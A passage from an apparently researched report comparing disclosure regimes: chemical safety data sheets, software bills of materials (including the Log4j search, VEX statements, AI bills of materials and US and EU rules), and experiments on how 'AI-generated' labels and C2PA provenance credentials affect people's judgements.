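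| Explosion at Napp Technologies, five deaths | Sheets for two ingredients gave opposite advice on using water | Emergency plans relied only on the sheets |
| Fire at Bartlo Packaging, three deaths | Omitted the explosion hazard | Firefighters read it before approaching |
| Gas release at a Georgia-Pacific mill, two deaths | Correctly warned of toxic gas on contact with acid | Contractors lacked the training to understand the danger |
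| Fire at BLSR Operating, three deaths | Never reached the truck drivers | Nobody had told them that their load could ignite |

The laboratory researcher's protection matched the sheet, which made the false entry more dangerous. At the Georgia-Pacific mill, an accurate sheet was no substitute for training. But investigators see only the accidents that happened, so these cases do not show how many accidents sheets have prevented. OSHA notes that none of the US Chemical Safety Board reports it examined listed an inaccurate sheet as a root or contributing cause, although several criticised the sheets.

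In 2027, European inspectors plan to look more closely at whether workplaces carry out the protective measures on their safety data sheets, according to Freyr Solutions' *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project focused on worker chemical safety*. The results, due in 2028, will not measure injuries directly but could show how often an accurate sheet leads to the right precautions.

### From documents to data

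Most large US companies handled safety data sheets electronically by 2004. But an electronic sheet can still be a page of prose, and someone may have to retype its contents into the company's chemical inventory. Exchange formats such as SDScom XML give each fact its own labelled field, so a customer's software can import an exposure limit directly.

Software could also perform several of the checks that Marcello recommends to employers. It could confirm that every section is present, that the hazards in section 2 agree with the label and with the transport information in section 14, and that different suppliers classify the same substance the same way. The BlueGreen Alliance project automated part of its comparison with official hazard lists, so software can help find some false entries as well as missing ones. But "latex gloves" would pass any check that required only a recognised glove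 material. To reject it, the software would need reliable data on which chemicals penetrate latex, and OSHA notes that for many chemicals nobody has tested this.

ECHA's headline results from REF-11 do not separate sheets by how suppliers sent them, so they cannot show whether automatic exchange reduces errors. They do suggest that a format with compulsory fields would help most with the 13% of sheets that lacked required parts, and much less with the 27% that had incorrect or implausible content.

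Automatic exchange could also replace outdated copies. *Passing REACH Enforcement SDS checks* (2025), by Ricardo, a consultancy that prepares sheets, describes national checks in which non-compliance fell from 50% to 35% when inspectors requested sheets directly from suppliers. If distributors' old copies caused the difference, a direct data connection might remove it, but the remaining non-compliant sheets would also reach customers faster.

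Errors can accumulate when companies combine chemicals. A paint manufacturer, for example, relies on its suppliers' sheets when it writes its own. If 27% of ingredient sheets contained an error and the errors were independent, a manufacturer that used five ingredients would have at least one faulty sheet 79% of the time (1 − 0.73⁵). Ricardo also warns that a wrong ingredient entry often leads to errors in the hazard classification and protective measures. If software imported these entries automatically, they might reach the next customer without anyone checking them. The software could deliver a correction just as quickly if somebody noticed the error.

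### How far the comparison with AI outputs holds

A chemical's hazards are mostly stable, and anyone with a sample can test them. After a fatal fire at a Bethlehem Steel plant, investigators measured the flash point of the liquid involved at about −2 °C, although the company's safety data sheet did not mention flammability. Someone investigating an AI-drafted discharge note has no equivalent test, because rerunning the model may produce a different draft, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model.

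Marcello stresses that a sheet describes a chemical's hazards, not the risk in a particular workplace. The employer must work out the risk from how much of the chemical people use, how they use it and for how long. A hospital must make the same kind of judgement from a model card. Every drum of a chemical has the same sheet, so chemical sheets have no counterpart to a record for a single note.

Each raw material in the Napp explosion had its own safety data sheet, but the danger arose when water reached the blend. A close parallel in AI is a hospital that passes AI-drafted notes to a second AI tool. The hospital would need to test the two together, since neither model card would describe the combination.

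AI systems also change faster. US chemical suppliers have three months to add significant new information to a sheet, but a model name can point to a different version overnight. A disclosure on the note therefore needs to include the exact version, or the hospital could consult the model card for the wrong version.

The European duty to send safety data sheet updates to recent customers would be useful for AI, although Marcello reports a 21% non-compliance rate for this duty in REF-11. Under a similar rule, a vendor that found a fault in its drafting tool would have to warn every hospital that had recently used the tool.

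## Repository studies and surveys of software bills of materials

Safety data sheets were first written for people to read, and companies later made parts of them machine-readable. A software bill of materials (SBOM) has been machine-readable from the start, so it is the best available test of whether disclosures work better when people don't have to read them.

### How a tool builds an SBOM

Most software consists largely of components that other people wrote. A hospital's appointment portal might use a reporting library to produce PDFs, and that library might use Log4j, a free Java library that logs events. The reporting library is then a direct dependency of the portal, and Log4j is a transitive dependency, which the portal's developers may never have chosen or even noticed.

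To generate an SBOM, a tool usually starts with the files where developers declare their dependencies. Some of these files give only a range of versions, such as "version 2.0 or later". Others, called lock files, record the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. Some tools also examine the finished program or look up missing details in online registries. The tool then writes the inventory in a standard format, usually SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, or CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP.

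A slightly simplified CycloneDX entry for Log4j could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "supplier": { "name": "Apache Software Foundation" },
  "name": "log4j-core",
  "version": "2.14.1",
  "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, which combines the package's source, name and version into one identifier that programs can look up in databases of known flaws. In 2021 NTIA set a minimum of seven fields for an SBOM. The entry above covers four of them: supplier, name, version and a unique identifier. The other three are the dependency relationships (here, the portal uses the reporting library, which uses Log4j), the SBOM's author and its creation time.

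### The search for Log4j

A flaw in Log4j, nicknamed Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into a login form. A wide range of products included Log4j, often as a transitive dependency, so many organisations did not know which of their systems contained it.

A hospital with SBOMs for all its software could have searched them for products containing log4j-core below version 2.15.0, the first release with a fix, and found the appointment portal. The security team could have followed the dependency entries upwards to see that Log4j came in through the reporting library, then taken the portal offline or applied a workaround until its supplier released an update. When the first fix turned out to be incomplete a few days later, they could have repeated the search with a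 higher version number.

The literature mostly describes how SBOMs could have helped organisations find Log4j faster. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies and cites one on nuclear power plants, which argues that an organisation with SBOMs for all its digital devices "could have readily performed" such a search. *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) also explains what a comprehensive SBOM would have allowed. Neither paper identifies an organisation that found Log4j faster because it had SBOMs, or estimates the hours saved.

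The search also works only if the hospital has an SBOM for each product, the SBOM matches the installed release, and it lists transitive dependencies with exact versions. If the portal's SBOM listed the reporting library but not that library's dependencies, the search would find nothing and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the portal was safe.

### VEX: is the product actually affected?

A product can contain a flawed component without being vulnerable. The portal might include Log4j but never call the flawed part. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, studied 2,414 open-source repositories and found in a case study that 92.0% of the warnings from SBOM-based scanners were false positives. Most of these false positives concerned code the program could never reach.

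The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is meant to reduce this waste. A VEX statement names a product and a flaw, and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. For the portal, it might look like this in one common format, again simplified:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2021-44228" },
  "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/appointment-portal@4.2" }],
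  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path"
}
```

The first line gives the Log4j flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the last explains why the supplier considers the portal safe. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) notes that SBOM formats can hold this information directly, but the recommended practice is to keep it in a separate document linked to the SBOM. A separate document makes sense because new flaws can be discovered at any time, while the list of components changes only when the supplier changes the product.

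A supplier that would rather not issue an update can say its product is "not affected", and customers can rarely check the claim. One practitioner told Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, that the only way to disprove such a statement is to build a working attack, which could make matters worse. Another, who used to work on the attackers' side, warned that hackers can combine several flaws that each look harmless. So the 92% figure probably overstates how many warnings developers can safely ignore permanently, although it is still a good reason to deal with reachable flaws first.

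Suppliers have been slow to publish VEX statements. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a private meeting on software security that researchers held in July 2025 with 12 participants from six US government agencies. Participants said that companies did not produce VEX statements unless a customer told them to, and that sharing information about flaws could expose a company to legal liability.

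### How many projects publish an SBOM

For *Wild SBOMs*, Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025) assembled by far the largest collection of SBOM files. They searched Software Heritage, an archive of more than 324 million public code repositories, for file names typical of SBOMs. After removing duplicates and files that a checking tool did not accept as SBOMs, they had 78,612 files left.

Those files appeared in more than 94 million repositories, but this does not mean that 94 million projects publish their own inventory. The total includes the same file again each time somebody copies a project, and a popular package that contains an SBOM can end up in many other projects.

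Novikov and colleagues give a better idea of how often developers publish SBOMs deliberately. They searched 26,823 repositories, nearly all among the most popular for their programming language. They excluded test files, SBOMs that came with other people's packages, and files that only stated the project's own licence. That left 620 files in 152 repositories, about 0.6% of the repositories searched. Just over half of the files came from Go projects.

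This percentage understates how many projects could supply an SBOM, because GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, can generate one on request, so developers don't need to store one. But it suggests that few open-source developers think their users need an SBOM.

The 620 files averaged 7.07 on an automated quality scale from 0 to 10. The scoring tool checks whether fields are present and well formed, not whether they match the software. The listed components had 2,202 different known vulnerabilities, though without VEX statements it is unclear how many put the projects at risk.

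### Complete fields and wrong contents

Whether SBOMs comply with the rules depends heavily on which rules one checks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 GitHub repositories in C/C++, Java and Python, first in October 2024 and again a year later with the latest versions of the tools. The two runs produced 55,444 SBOMs. In the 2024 results, every tool filled in all the fields that SPDX and CycloneDX make mandatory. Most of these fields describe the SBOM itself, such as its format version, so a tool can fill them in without any information about the software.

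*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) checked SBOMs that GitHub had generated for 10,000 popular repositories, 1,000 in each of ten languages, for NTIA's seven fields. None complied, because GitHub never names the supplier of a component. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because a hospital searching for Log4j needs the component's name and version much more than the name of the foundation that publishes it.

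Missing versions are a more serious problem. In Swift, 98.8% of GitHub's SBOMs gave a version for every direct dependency. In Java, the language of Log4j, only 41.4% did, and in Python 29.9%. When a direct dependency has no version, GitHub's tool also leaves out everything that dependency relies on. If the portal's SBOM listed the reporting library without a version, Log4j would be missing from the SBOM.

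Listing a component without its exact version also produces more false alarms. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python package, in a public vulnerability database. The database returned two vulnerabilities for version 77.0.3 and six when no version was given, including some that affected other releases but not 77.0.3.

The tools also list different packages for the same program. Wang and colleagues compared the tools in pairs and found that the average match between their package lists was 7.84% for C/C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. One tool, ScanCode, found almost no dependencies and lowered these averages, but even the best pair reached only 63.90% in Java. A year later the averages had not improved. The packages listed by a tool's new and old versions matched by only about half on average, ranging from 3% for one tool to 97% for another. Depending on the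 tool, a company that updates it may therefore see large changes in an SBOM even if the software being described is the same.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the standards, which do not state clearly whether an SBOM must cover transitive dependencies or every programming language in a project. Tools can also miss dependency files with unusual names, such as the "install.txt" that some Python projects use instead of "requirements.txt".

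Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the tools' accuracy on a sample of 200 repositories in each of three languages, using each language's own software to determine the true dependencies. The table compares GitHub's tool with Microsoft's. The last column is the product of the two averages before it, so it is only a rough estimate of how many real components appear with the right version.

| Language | Tool | Real components found | Correct version, if found | Found with correct version |
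|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GitHub | 57.3% | 21.6% | about 12% |
| Python | Microsoft | 66.4% | 69.8% | about 46% |
| Java | GitHub | 38.2% | 53.7% | about 21% |
| Java | Microsoft | 98.4% | 95.6% | about 94% |
| JavaScript | GitHub | 86.7% | 90.4% | about 78% |
| JavaScript | Microsoft | 80.3% | 88.8% | about 71% |

If Log4j were as easy to detect as the average Java component, an SBOM from Microsoft's tool would almost always list it with the right version, while one from GitHub's tool would do so about a fifth of the time. The hospital could not tell the difference from the files. In Python, GitHub's SBOMs were longer than Microsoft's but less accurate. The JavaScript results probably overstate how well both tools perform, because Bhuiyan and colleagues included only projects with lock files.

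Even the correct list of a project's packages depends partly on which packages are counted. Wang and colleagues tested accuracy on 100 Python repositories, but counted the packages that developers had declared or that the code imported, rather than everything that ends up installed. Microsoft's tool found only 24.38% of these packages, and 74.4% of the packages had no explicit version anywhere in the project. When a project doesn't state a version, a tool can only install the software and record the version it gets, which may differ from the one a particular customer is running.

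### Who reads SBOMs, and for what

Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners about SBOMs, then surveyed others on 26 statements and received 65 valid responses. Of the respondents, 83.1% agreed that third-party components generally came without SBOMs, and 75.4% agreed that there were very few tools for using them. One interviewee, a consultant with five years of SBOM experience, said that SBOM production was ahead of consumption. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and emails to more than 2,000 GitHub developers, so respondents were probably more interested in SBOMs than most practitioners.

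Another interviewee questioned why a software company would need SBOMs when its developers' package managers already hold the same information. That objection is fair for the company that writes the software, but a hospital that buys the portal has no access to the developers' package manager, so it has much more to gain from an SBOM.

*BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023) surveyed several groups, including software practitioners, open-source developers and lawyers. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, 31 of 138 practitioners in that study used the SBOMs they received, and 20 of the 31 did so weekly. About 81% of these users tracked vulnerabilities with them. SBOMs could also help buyers choose between suppliers, but practitioners in another study that O'Donoghue and colleagues reviewed often thought this impractical because the final product may not exist when the customer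 signs the contract.

More recently, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies in the United States and Europe for *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*. They found that SBOM production was still low and consumption was not yet happening, even though all nine companies had mature security teams and were working specifically on the security of their software supply chains. Companies with weaker security programmes are unlikely to be further ahead.

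The government staff in Hamer and colleagues' account wanted to use SBOMs but struggled to get good ones. Some vendors claimed they could not produce them, supplied incomplete lists, or said only that they used open-source software. One participant had resorted to requesting a product's source code and generating the SBOM from it. Another said that when a new version of a product arrived, staff could use the SBOM to find the changed components instead of analysing all the code again.

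Programs that read SBOMs also have problems. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a test in which two popular scanners, Trivy and Grype, examined the same 1,151 SBOMs. Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype 43,553, a sevenfold difference. This partly supports the prediction that software will act reliably on fields for which someone has written a rule. A program can match names and versions against a database on a large scale, but the number of warnings depends largely on which program is used, and a person still has to decide what to do about them.

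Suppliers may also be tempted to alter the data to pass customers' checks. An interviewee in Xia and colleagues' study described how a release engineer might change an SBOM at the last minute to stop the customer rejecting the product. A digital signature would not prevent this, since the company would sign the altered file. The same incentive led websites to send false P3P codes, although an SBOM is easier to check if the customer can analyse the program itself.

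### Do SBOMs lead to faster patching or fewer breaches?

None of these studies measured either outcome, and no published study appears to have done so. O'Donoghue and colleagues reviewed 40 studies, which mainly propose uses for SBOMs, test tools or survey practitioners, and called for more rigorous evaluation of SBOMs' effectiveness. In one survey they covered, 17 experts rated the usefulness of SBOMs against supply-chain attacks at an average of 4.2 out of 5, but this measures the experts' confidence rather than how many attacks SBOMs prevented.

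Simply comparing companies with and without SBOMs would be misleading, because companies that maintain good SBOMs probably also have larger security teams and better records of their equipment, so they would patch faster anyway. A more convincing study would introduce searchable SBOMs in some departments of a large organisation before others, then measure how long each department took to find and fix the next serious flaw. A single organisation would probably have too few breaches to compare, but it could measure search and patching times after every major flaw.

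### What governments require

US policy on SBOMs began with federal purchasing in May 2021, when Executive Order 14028 called for suppliers of software to the government to provide them. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to have suppliers state that they followed secure development practices, and a standard form for these statements followed in 2023. The form covers a company's practices rather than the contents of its product. One participant in the 2025 meeting compared this to a clean kitchen that can still produce dangerous food.

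In January 2025 another executive order, 14144, called for machine-readable evidence in place of a signed form. A new administration withdrew that requirement later in the year. Participants in the July meeting agreed that the wording on SBOMs was voluntary in practice, and vendors had used this to refuse requests. In January 2026 the budget office rescinded its 2022 instructions. Its new memorandum, M-26-05, lets each agency decide what evidence of security it needs. Agencies may still require SBOMs in their contracts, but suppliers no longer face a common federal demand for attestation. One participant had found that a large agency could use its size to overcome a vendor's resistance, which smaller agencies cannot do.

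The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most products with digital elements to draw up a machine-readable SBOM. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, duties to report actively exploited flaws started on 11 September 2026, and the SBOM duty follows on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers that don't comply risk fines and exclusion from the EU market. However, they do not have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, and it needs to cover only direct dependencies. An SBOM that met this minimum could list the portal's reporting library and omit Log4j. Anyone looking for Log4j would also need the reporting library's own SBOM.

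Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers to submit an SBOM to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Unlike most SBOMs on GitHub, these have a professional reader who can refuse permission to sell the product. But studies of open-source repositories cannot show how accurate these SBOMs are, because device manufacturers' code is mostly private.

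### AI bills of materials

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) for a discharge-note tool would list its software libraries but could leave out the model and the data behind it. An AI bill of materials adds the training datasets, the base model, the settings and the code that produced the finished model. Both main SBOM formats now have fields for these. In Xia and colleagues' survey, 47.7% agreed that SBOMs for AI software differ from ordinary ones and 24.6% disagreed. Xia and colleagues point out that data and models may change much more often than the list of libraries, and suggest keeping the version histories of data and models in a separate register that the bill of materials refers to.

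Adoption is at an early stage. SPDX introduced its AI fields in version 3.0, and none of the 620 files that Novikov and colleagues collected in 2025 used that version.

Some tools assemble an AI bill of materials from what a developer has already published. One called ALOHA does this for models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. If the developer's description omits a dataset, the resulting inventory will omit it too. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that records the facts itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings, but cannot run any other code on the platform. The platform then works through these steps:

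1. It trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings and the software environment.
2. It computes a hash of every input and output, including the dataset, the finished model and the test results.
3. It lists these hashes in a signed record of the training run.
4. It writes an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format that refers to this record, and signs that too.

A hospital that received the model could check the signature and hashes, much as it would check a C2PA manifest, and would notice if the developer had swapped in a different model after training. In tests, producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

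The platform limits developers to certain kinds of training in one framework, TensorFlow, and does not accept custom scripts. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Companies that build large language models rely on their own training code and would be unlikely to accept such limits. Other projects, such as Atlas, use special hardware that isolates the training process and produces evidence of what ran there. This could allow more flexibility, but it ties the developer to particular chips, which have had security weaknesses.

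The platform also can't check the quality of what it records, so it would hash a deliberately corrupted dataset like any other. Whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key must be trustworthy, since they could issue a false record. The current version covers only training, so it does not show which model a hospital's software used for a particular note.

The most promising use of AI bills of materials resembles the search for Log4j. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention LAION-5B, a large public image dataset in which Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material. With reliable bills of materials, an investigator could search for every model trained on that dataset. Hashes alone would miss altered copies, because removing or resizing even one image would change the file's hash. The bill of materials would also have to record which dataset the altered file came from, and the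 platform would know this only if it had made the changes itself.

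## Controlled experiments with people and software that read AI disclosures

Few studies of software bills of materials measured whether the data changed anyone's decisions. The evidence is better for visible "AI-generated" labels, which researchers have tested in randomised experiments. Chance determines who sees an item with a label and who sees it without one, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the label. Most of these experiments use news and social media posts. Researchers have also tested extra information for clinicians who receive AI advice, and they have begun to test AI agents as readers.

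### Labels on true and false claims

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "False" label.

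Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had done all the writing without human supervision, but they did not think it meant false. A doctor might assume the same about a discharge note that showed only HL7's basic AI code, even if a physician had corrected the draft.

Later studies have mostly found the same loss of credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most of this research. The label again lowered perceived accuracy but had little other effect. However, The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which a label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible.

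*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on image labels, run with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If we ranked 100 people who saw no label from least to most convinced, the average person who saw the label would come about 44th instead of 50th.

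Every image in that study was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true claims and human-made images. Its 1,354 participants from the US and EU each judged 24 posts, six for each combination of claim (true or false) and image (AI or human-made). Some participants saw no labels, some saw labels on all the AI images, and some saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

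When false claims came with AI images, participants correctly rejected them 84.9% of the time if the image was labelled and 82.1% if it was not. But labels made participants less likely to believe true claims with AI images (correct judgements fell from about 45% to 40%) and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images (correct judgements fell from about 72% to 68%). These approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true.

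In these figures, labels make readers' judgements about 3 percentage points more accurate on false claims with AI images and about 5 points less accurate on true ones. If both errors matter equally, labels improve judgements of posts with AI images only when roughly two-thirds of those posts are false. This threshold is uncertain, partly because Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to create the true posts by rewriting captions. But many AI images online are decorations or jokes, and labelling all of them could easily do more harm than good to readers' judgement.

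Of the participants who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms, but they did not trust the labels completely. Among those whose labels were all correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none.

### Labels of origin and labels of risk

Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that give an item's origin, such as "AI-generated", with labels that warn about its content, such as "False" or "Misleading". In their first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 SD, "False" by 0.23 SD and "AI-generated" by 0.14 SD, though the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that both gave the AI origin and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 SD.

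The difference was clearer for sharing. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced that willingness.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found almost no difference between the effects of "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Belief that the pictured event had happened fell by 0.27 SD with the "AI-generated" label and by 0.28 SD with the "Misleading" label. However, the "Misleading" label also included smaller text disclosing that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups learned the image's origin and the experiment tested only whether an added warning made a difference.

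A large advantage of risk labels is that a true post with an AI illustration does not need one. But someone has to check the post's claim before adding a risk label, whereas an image generator can automatically record that it was used.

More context may also make an origin label less misleading. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. The images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs.

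### The effect on items without a label

Readers of partly labelled news feeds tend to take a missing warning as a good sign, whereas the economic theory of unravelling assumes that buyers are suspicious of a seller who stays silent. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed this for fact-checkers' warnings by comparing headline ratings from people who saw warnings on some headlines with ratings from people who saw none. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032 on a 0-to-1 scale and raised belief in the unmarked ones by 0.011.

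Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect, because readers may take the absence of a warning to mean that a headline has passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Adding "Verified" labels to some headlines countered the effect, presumably because readers no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

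Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. Each participant saw six AI images and six real photographs, and in the two label groups three of the AI images had a label. People in those groups rated the unlabelled images as slightly more authentic than the control group did (by 0.057 SD, about a fifth of the label's effect on labelled images).

A small effect on each unlabelled item can add up when most items have no label. If both effects stayed the same size whatever share of AI images a platform labelled, labelling fewer than about one in six would increase overall belief in AI images. This estimate probably overstates the danger, because the increase in belief in unlabelled images was clearest for real photographs. For unlabelled AI images alone, it was smaller and could have been zero. People who rarely see a label may also draw no conclusion from its absence.

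Other studies disagree about how much labelling some content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 respondents, found that partial labelling had this effect, and that labels reduced belief in posts with AI images even when their claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence that labels make later, unlabelled political images seem human-made, and found that labels did not affect whether people thought the images were truthful. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover to unlabelled headlines. On balance, the spillover seems real but small for images, and there is little sign of it for text.

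A label's effect can also depend on the items around it. The eye-tracking paper describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. If hospitals eventually put an AI code on nearly every record, doctors may therefore stop distrusting the records that have it.

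### From stated beliefs to actions

Most of these results come from survey questions that people answered within minutes of seeing a post, with nothing at stake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to look for false claims and explained the labels in advance. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post, yet some respondents said they had missed the label at first glance. People scrolling through a real feed would presumably miss labels more often. A single session also cannot show whether people start to ignore a label after seeing it hundreds of times.

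Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, came closer to measuring real behaviour. They gave 2,870 UK adults the same article from the news site The Conversation, with either the original press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Half of each group also saw a line under the picture naming its source. Participants could then sign up for the site's weekly newsletter.

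| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, but even with the label, only about half said the AI image was AI-generated. The differences in sign-ups could all be due to chance. The study was large enough to rule out moderate effects on sign-ups, but it could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

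People who believed the picture was AI-generated were much less likely to sign up for the newsletter, whichever picture they had seen. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the image drive demand for the newsletter, but their experiment randomised the pictures and labels, not the beliefs. Someone who already distrusted the site might both decline the newsletter and suspect its photographs, especially since participants were asked about the image after the newsletter was offered. When they used only the change in belief that the random labels produced, the estimated effect on sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether beliefs affect demand.

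Labels also seem to have little effect on how persuasive arguments are. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. PsyPost reports that the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average and that the labels made no significant difference, possibly because readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while a picture is evidence only if the scene really happened.

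Trials on working platforms would help settle how much labels matter in everyday use. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026) registers one such trial, planned for February to April 2026 on a major knowledge-sharing platform. The trial compares several ways of labelling AI content and measures engagement as well as credibility.

### Showing provenance details

A platform that reads a C2PA manifest can show a much more detailed label than "AI-generated". *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people considered more detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy, and were no less willing to engage with the posts.

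It is harder to tell whether detail improves people's judgement. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed an imitation Twitter feed to 595 people in the US and UK. Participants first rated nine images and videos without provenance information. They then rated them again with a small icon that opened a panel showing who had signed the file, when, and what edits they had made. For composites, which combine several pictures, the panel also showed the originals.

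The provenance details helped most with the two types of deceptive composite. Agreement with the false claim about the picture fell by 0.92 points on a five-point scale for one type and 0.82 for the other. Everyone saw the provenance panel in the second round, so part of the change might come from rating the same items twice, but a fall this large is probably mostly due to the panel.

About half of the participants saw a feed in which some credentials were incomplete or invalid. A credential is incomplete if, for example, someone edited the file in a program that does not support C2PA. It is invalid if someone has tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these terms because platforms often introduce new labels without explanation.

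| Credential | Change in belief when the claim was true | Change in belief when the claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Belief should rise in the middle column and fall in the last one. Normal credentials moved people slightly in the right direction in both, but incomplete and invalid credentials made them more sceptical of everything, including genuine news photographs. Each figure for an incomplete or invalid credential comes from a single item, but half of the participants saw the same items with normal credentials, allowing a fairer comparison. Compared with a normal credential, an incomplete one made the change in belief 0.43 points less favourable for one genuine news photograph, and an invalid one made it 1.16 points less favourable for another. For the composite with an incomplete credential, the missing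 information made no significant difference, so the fall of 0.86 probably came from seeing the original pictures.

Participants confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". A newspaper could therefore lose credibility because its photo editor used old software, while a skilled forger who declared every edit would have a normal credential.

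In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues report more favourable results from late 2024. Their 6,114 participants in the US, UK and Norway saw news previews with no credentials, a logo, basic source details, or a full panel describing checks and edits. On a seven-point scale, trust in the news outlet was 0.13 points higher with the logo than with no credentials, 0.29 higher with source details and 0.50 higher with the full panel. Outlets that people initially trusted less, such as The Sun, gained slightly more than outlets like the BBC.

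The experiment by Trattner and colleagues is good evidence that publishers have a reason to adopt credentials. It does not show that credentials help readers spot deception, because it included no AI-generated images and no false or broken credentials. The researchers also filled gaps in the metadata with generated details and used standard placeholder text for the edits. Readers could not tell that they had done this and still trusted the outlets more, so a dishonest publisher might get the same benefit from a detailed but false record.

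Real feeds will contain some items with good credentials, some with broken credentials and some with none. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls for research on how people interpret this mixture, and for displays that distinguish stronger from weaker provenance signals.

### Clinicians and people choosing a model

Unlike most participants in label experiments, clinicians have expertise and a definite decision to make. Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations of the AI's advice, such as a highlighted area on a scan, help them. The recent review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

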